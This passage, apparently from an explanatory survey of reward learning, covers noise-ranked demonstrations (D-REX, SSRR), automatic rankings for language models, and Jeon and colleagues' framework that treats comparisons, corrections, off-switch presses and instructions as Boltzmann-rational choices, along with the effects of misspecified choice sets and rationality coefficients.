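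D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen and colleagues proved that if three trajectories have different noise levels and the returns of the best and worst are fixed, the ranking loss is lowest when the middle return lies exactly halfway between them. Noise levels of 0%, 50% and 100% therefore lead to the same middle return as 0%, 1% and 100%. The proof assumes the middle return can take any value, but a real network must give similar screens similar scores, so the distortion may be smaller in practice.

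Their alternative, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), predicts the size of the drop:

1. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL that produces a reward function as well as a policy, trains on the demonstrations. The researchers add noise to the policy during this training so that the reward function also learns to judge noisy behaviour. They call this version Noisy-AIRL.
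2. The policy acts at many noise levels, and the initial reward function scores each trajectory.
3. The program fits a sigmoid to these scores, which smooths out errors in the initial reward.
4. A new reward network learns to give each trajectory the return that the curve predicts for its noise level. If the curve gives 95 at 10% noise and 20 at 60%, those are the targets, and the loss is the squared difference.

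The table compares the two methods. The correlations measure how well the learned reward agrees with the true one. The middle correlation column gives the results of applying D-REX's ranking loss to trajectories from Noisy-AIRL, which separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the data.

| Robot | Best demonstration | D-REX policy | SSRR policy | Correlation: D-REX | Correlation: D-REX's loss, Noisy-AIRL data | Correlation: SSRR |
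|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 | −0.023 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 | 0.621 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

On Hopper, most of the improvement came from better data. D-REX's loss did nearly as well as SSRR when both used trajectories from Noisy-AIRL, and SSRR's correlation with the true reward fell to −0.050 when its trajectories came from a behavioural clone instead. (The paper's introduction gives D-REX a correlation of 0.797 on Hopper, but in the full results that figure belongs to D-REX's loss on data from ordinary AIRL.) On Ant, the curve mattered far more. For both methods, the researchers trained policies on whichever of five reward functions agreed best with the true reward, which is possible only on a benchmark where the true reward is known.

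Chen and colleagues also taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations. The arm succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 20% for AIRL, and its successful strokes returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did. Random joint speeds were unsuitable for a physical arm, so the researchers added smooth disturbances instead.

A year later, the same researchers questioned the use of noise to produce rankings. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, point out that noise does little harm when the robot is idle anyway. Adding noise may also never produce the worst trajectories. A simulated cheetah that acts at random stays roughly where it is, which scores higher than running backwards.

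They tried three other ways of making an imitator worse: giving it fewer demonstrations, a smaller network, or a stronger penalty on the size of its weights. On HalfCheetah, varying the weight penalty gave a correlation of 0.996 and a policy that scored 8,022, almost three times SSRR's result. On Ant, all three variants scored about 950, below the best demonstration's 1,559, although the reward learned by varying the number of demonstrations had a correlation of 0.941. The assumption that a greater handicap produces a worse imitator could also fail. Policies with a weight penalty of 1 or 100 performed well, while one with a penalty of 10 acted at random.

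### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

If the recordings come from people of different ability, those differences can replace artificial noise. *Imitating the Imperfect* trains a model to guess which demonstrator produced each action. Actions typical of the skilled demonstrators get high scores, and the program alternates between estimating these scores and each demonstrator's skill. Nobody can tell from the data alone which end of the scale is good, so an expert checks a few actions. The researchers used five checks, but one worked about as well.

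They object that return may not fall steadily with noise in complex tasks, but they did not test this or run D-REX for comparison. Their results also address a different problem, recovering good behaviour from mixed data rather than extrapolating beyond it. In the harder test, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's data came from a well-trained policy. The method scored 5,932 on Ant, compared with 6,766 for the well-trained policy and 1,473 for the best competitor without access to the quality labels.

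Kim and colleagues' 2026 work on learning without an optimal demonstrator uses no rankings. Instead, someone states a limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls below the best possible return. If the limit is 0.1, and under some candidate reward function the best policy would earn 0.8 while the demonstrator earns 0.6, the gap is 0.2 and the program discards the candidate. It keeps only the functions that pass this test for every demonstrator, so adding demonstrators can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

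This works even when two demonstrators are equally good at different parts of a task, so no strict ranking exists. Kim and colleagues also prove that the surviving rewards can come close to those that make the optimal policy best, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, provided the demonstrators' behaviour is varied enough. They note that D-REX's theorem guarantees better performance but not recovery of these rewards. Their own guarantee depends on the stated limits, and the program may discard the true reward if a limit is too strict.

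### Automatic rankings for language models

Researchers have also ranked language model outputs automatically. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) assumed that larger models give better answers than smaller ones, and that more or better examples in the prompt improve the answers. They credit these assumptions to a 2021 paper by Askell and others, and cite neither T-REX nor D-REX. Their method, ALMoST, uses the assumptions to rank answers from five combinations of model and prompt, then trains a reward model on the resulting pairs.

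The researchers say that the assumed order is often wrong, so they filter the pairs. One filter removes evasive answers and many pairs in which the supposedly better answer is suspiciously short. Another keeps a pair only if a reward model trained on answers from a question-and-answer website ranks the two answers in the same order. The final reward model matched 65.2% of human preferences on a separate test set. Without the filters, accuracy fell to 55.5%, below the 59.4% from always picking the longer answer.

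*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method for teaching a language model one person's writing style. The paper cites D-REX for using noise to remove the need for human rankings, and adapts D-REX's theorem on beating the demonstrator. DITTO ranks a handful of the person's own texts above the current model's outputs, and ranks those outputs above the ones from earlier versions of the model. This assumes that the model improves with each round of training, which the researchers found is usually true but cannot guarantee.

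Given seven texts from each of 20 authors, DITTO won 77% of comparisons with other methods, in which GPT-4 judged which output was closer to the author's writing. The part of DITTO most like D-REX, ranking versions of the model against each other, contributed little. In a test on half of the authors, removing it lowered the win rate from 70.1% to 68.1%. Generating all the model's outputs at the start, instead of throughout training, lowered the win rate to 57.3%. In a separate study, 16 people preferred DITTO's emails to those of other methods in 68.8% of comparisons. None of these tests measured whether the model wrote better than the person it learned from.

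## Reading every kind of feedback as a choice

T-REX and D-REX learn only from rankings, but people also reveal what they want when they push a robot's arm, give it an instruction or switch it off. Jeon and colleagues proposed treating all of these as choices. A person who presses the off switch could have left the robot alone, so the press is evidence about the reward.

### The recipe

1. List the options the person chose from, including options that nobody showed them. This is the choice set.
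2. Decide which robot trajectory, or which range of trajectories, each option stands for. This is the grounding. It is needed because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a button press or a sentence.
3. Assume that the person picks better options more often, according to the formula below.
4. Use Bayes' rule to update the robot's beliefs about the reward.

P(option) = exp(β × reward of option) / sum of exp(β × reward) over the whole choice set

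new belief in a reward function ∝ old belief × P(option the person picked, if that function is true)

If an option stands for several trajectories, its reward is the average of their rewards. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. If two options have rewards of 1 and 0, the person picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. At β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry rule, so T-REX's ranking loss is a case of comparison feedback. D-REX's rankings don't fit this framework, because they come from noise rather than a person's choices.

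Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential by starting from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by ε on average. Many patterns of choice have that average. The formula above is the pattern with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds the fewest assumptions beyond that average, and each ε corresponds to one β. In the example, β = 1 gives an average reward of 0.73, so ε is 0.27. This makes the formula a reasonable default when nothing else is known about a person's mistakes, but it is not evidence that people's mistakes actually follow this pattern.

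### Choice sets and groundings

| Feedback | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | Itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Off switch | Press, or do nothing | Press: the path so far, then standing still. Nothing: the full planned path |
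| Language | Every instruction the person might have given | All trajectories that fit the instruction, equally likely |
| Proxy reward | Every reward function a designer might have written | What the robot does in the training environments when given that function |
| Reward and punishment | +1 or −1 | +1: what the robot did. −1: what the person expected it to do |
| Initial state of the world | Every state the robot might have found on arrival | All the histories of human activity that end in that state, equally likely |

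The options the person passed over can matter a great deal. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The last row covers evidence that nobody meant to give. If a carpet lies on the shortest route and shows no footprints, people have probably been avoiding it.

Jeon and colleagues had to alter three of the original methods to make them fit. They extended the off-switch game from a single move, as in earlier work, to a whole trajectory. They stopped treating reward and punishment as literal scores, because studies had found that people judge a robot relative to their expectations. For the initial state, the original method added up the probabilities of all possible histories, while the new version averages their rewards before taking the exponential, which generally gives a different answer.

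The recipe is also meant for kinds of feedback that don't exist yet. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds a new correction, in which the person moves something in the scene instead of pushing the robot.

### One press of the off switch

Suppose a robot is about to cross some lava and doesn't know whether lava is bad. Crossing is worth −2 if lava is bad and +1 if it is harmless, while stopping is worth 0 either way. The robot starts by giving each possibility a probability of 0.50, and the person presses the switch.

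With β = 1, the probability of a press is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88 if lava is bad and 1 / (1 + exp(1)) = 0.27 if it is harmless. The belief that lava is bad rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77. With β = 5, a press is almost certain if lava is bad and has a probability of 0.007 if it is harmless, so the belief rises to 0.99.

The robot then asks the person to compare the crossing with a detour worth 0.5, and the person prefers the detour. With β = 1, the probability of this answer is 0.92 if lava is bad and 0.38 if it is harmless. The robot's belief that lava is bad rises from 0.77 to 0.89. The robot can combine any mixture of feedback types by multiplying their probabilities in this way, as long as each piece of feedback depends only on the reward and not on the other pieces.

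### Experiments with simulated people

Jeon and colleagues simulated every human in their experiments, using a true reward that they had set themselves.

The first experiment was a case study of a robot arm that had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. The researchers considered 1,371 possible weightings of these three goals. They began with a proxy reward that worked in two training environments, but many weightings that fitted it produced bad behavior in two test environments. After feedback from one improved trajectory and one comparison, every remaining weighting gave the right trajectory in all four environments.

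The second experiment tested which type of feedback a robot should request. It used eight gridworlds (simple maps made of squares), four of them held back for testing, and 50 simulated true rewards. At each of ten steps, the program requested the demonstration or comparison predicted to rule out the most reward functions. Demonstrations were best early on, and comparisons better later for fine-tuning. Ibarz and colleagues had already used that order on Atari games. But the simulated people never made mistakes, which favours demonstrations.

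The third experiment introduced meta-choice, the idea that when several types of feedback are available, the type a person picks is itself evidence about the reward. Suppose a person can correct the robot's path or switch it off, and every possible correction leads through lava. Switching the robot off is then stronger evidence that lava is bad than it would be if the switch were the only option. If the person corrects the path instead, reaching the goal probably matters.

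To model this, the researchers applied the choice formula twice, first to the type of feedback and then to the options within that type. The first stage has its own rationality coefficient, β₀. Robots that modeled the first stage had lower regret, which is the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. Their advantage grew with β₀. But if the person picked the type at random, assuming a deliberate choice distorted the robot's beliefs and led to high regret. Jeon and colleagues recommend dropping that assumption for people who are poor at choosing between types.

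Some reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, doubted that Jeon and colleagues' paper was more than a literature review. One wrote that the best formalisms work like a periodic table and reveal new methods, and that this one did not. That reviewer recommended acceptance after the researchers supplied new experiments and analyses. Others asked what would happen if β were wrong, and pointed out that the framework left out how much effort each type of feedback takes. According to the meta-review, the reviewers came to agree that the framework made existing methods easier to compare and that meta-choice was new and useful enough. In the final version, the researchers say that effort would be easy to add, but none of their experiments includes it.

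### The wrong choice set

The robot sees what a person chose but usually has to guess what else the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, fuller packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

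The off-switch example also depends on which options the robot assumes the person had. If the robot assumes that the person could also have sent it on the detour, the press raises the robot's belief that lava is bad to only 0.66 instead of 0.77. Stopping is worse than the detour whether or not lava is bad, so the press is weaker evidence about the lava.

Freedman and colleagues used gridworlds to test five kinds of error in a robot's assumptions about a person's choice set, with 24 trials for each. The simulated person always gave the best demonstration in their own choice set. Median regret relative to a robot that knew the true choice set was zero for every kind of error. One kind was much more harmful than the rest, with a mean regret of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7. In these trials, the robot wrongly assumed that the person could give the best demonstration overall, and it left out some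 demonstrations that the person could give.

This error can make a robot infer the opposite of what a person wants. Suppose the person can only demonstrate two long routes through a lot of lava and picks the slightly less bad one. If the robot assumes the person chose from a set in which every other route is shorter and touches less lava, it concludes that the person wants long routes and lava.

When the robot's set included everything the person could do and some better options, the mean regret was only 0.23. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a large choice set, since a large set is more likely to contain something worse than what the person did. They mostly drew the choice sets at random, though, so the experiments don't show how often people's real limitations would cause the harmful kind of error.

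### The wrong rationality coefficient

If the person in the off-switch example pressed the switch by accident and lava is harmless, a robot that assumes β = 1 is 77% sure of something false, and one that assumes β = 5 is 99% sure. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, proved that when a person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations at any β. They conclude that guessing β too low is safer than guessing it too high.

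A better solution is to measure β. Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people a known reward, asked for feedback on it, and found the β that best explained their answers. In gridworlds, this worked nearly as well as knowing the true β, and much better than assuming β = 1 when the feedback was very noisy. It also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or focused on extreme moments, but not when they were too optimistic.

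One β for all types of feedback is also a poor assumption, because some types are harder to give. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. A robot that assumed 1 for both chose poorly which type to request, so guessing too low can also lead to poor choices.

At low values of β, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations, even when β was the same for both. A careless demonstrator can pick any of a huge number of trajectories, most of which reveal little, whereas a robot can choose two trajectories whose comparison will be useful. Starting with demonstrations, as in Jeon and colleagues' experiment, therefore makes sense only if the demonstrator is fairly reliable.

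In a user study with seven people, the researchers used slippery controls to make demonstrations difficult. Measuring β improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference to learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Measuring β helped most when the robot chose which type of feedback to request.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives each comparison its own β, so that answers likely to reflect a bias count for less.

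### People who do not choose this way

Adjusting β changes how often the model predicts that people will make mistakes, but it always predicts that small mistakes are more common than large ones. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that this is too simple, because how people give feedback depends on their personality and knowledge, the setting, and what they learn or how tired they become along the way. Their position paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how much these factors matter.

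*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) offers some evidence. Its model, which allows for people who repeat the same mistake, predicted human behaviour better than the standard formula. If the formula can't explain what people do when the reward is known, a robot that uses it is unlikely to infer an unknown reward correctly from their behaviour. The researchers did not test whether their own model learns better rewards.

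The formula remains popular despite these objections. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) acknowledges them but still uses choices and groundings as its general model of feedback.

### Too many options to compute

Large choice sets may be safer, but they are hard to use. For a demonstration, the formula adds up a term for every trajectory the person could have produced. With four possible moves at each of 50 steps, there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, trajectories.

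*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) avoids this by using only trajectories that the program has already recorded. (This is a different Brown from the one behind T-REX and D-REX.) Its method, LEOPARD, turns feedback into partial rankings, with good demonstrations above the program's own attempts and failed demonstrations below them. It then treats each trajectory as a choice from a set that contains itself and everything ranked below it. If A, B and C have returns of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.67 (A chosen from all three) × 0.73 (B chosen over C) = 0.49.

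The researchers tested LEOPARD in four simulated environments with artificial feedback. Given comparisons and good demonstrations, it clearly outperformed two other methods, including the common approach of learning from demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. However, LEOPARD also had the ranking of the demonstrations, which the other methods could not use. No mixture of feedback types was best in every environment.

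The method covers fewer types of feedback than the original framework. It leaves out corrections, language and the initial state, and the researchers have not tested its versions of several other types. It also ranks good demonstrations above everything the program does, even if the program becomes better than the demonstrator. Ibarz and colleagues made the same assumption in their automatic labels, which hurt performance in Breakout.

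### Comparing and combining feedback types

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six types of feedback in ten simulated environments, covering walking robots, one robot-arm task and motorway driving. Four of the types were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two were descriptions, which score a group of similar situations, and comparisons between two such groups. For each type, a program generated 10,000 pieces of feedback from the true reward or from expert policies. The researchers trained a reward network on each type and then a policy on each learned reward.

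The two descriptive types generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did best in the Swimmer task. Descriptions also worked best with noisy feedback. But each description gave the network the average true reward of a group of situations, which is far more direct information than a person is likely to provide. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be difficult to collect.

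Agreement between the learned and true rewards poorly predicted how well a policy would do. In Humanoid, some policies came close to expert performance even though their learned rewards agreed poorly with the true one. In Ant, the policies were poor despite high agreement. Tien and colleagues' robots had also failed with rewards that predicted comparisons accurately.

Averaging the six reward networks matched the best single type in HalfCheetah, but did no better than the average single type in Walker2d. One problem with averaging is that the networks may use different scales. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single reward network on comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together, with a separate probability formula for each. In their formula for stops, unlike Jeon and colleagues', the person becomes more likely to intervene as the robot's mistakes build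 up.

On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward, the combined method scored between 93.5 and 100 in six environments. Averaging separate networks scored 54.9, 47.3 and 59.9 in three of them. But in Lunar Lander, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, compared with 93.5 for the combined method. In the gridworlds, a single informative type of feedback also often beat a mixture when the total amount of feedback was fixed.

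Baur and colleagues also corrupted one type of feedback at a time without giving the model any information about the corruption. In two gridworlds, the combination kept at least 90% of its performance when the bad data were comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% to 50% when they were demonstrations. This feedback was also simulated, so the results are weak evidence of how the combination would perform with people who make similar mistakes in every type.

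Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, used the framework to ask which feedback a teacher who knows the true reward should give. Demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions when the teacher could give only five pieces of feedback, but comparisons ruled out the most when feedback was unlimited. The unlimited-feedback result is consistent with the D-REX paper's proof about full rankings.

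The researchers also proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. If no route in a building passes a staircase, feedback given there can't show how the robot should treat stairs. Their algorithm first picks a varied set of environments, then the most informative feedback within them. In tests on ten unseen gridworlds, rewards taught this way led to zero regret, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback left substantial regret. The teacher in these tests made no mistakes and knew the exact true reward, which a person training a robot usually can't write down.
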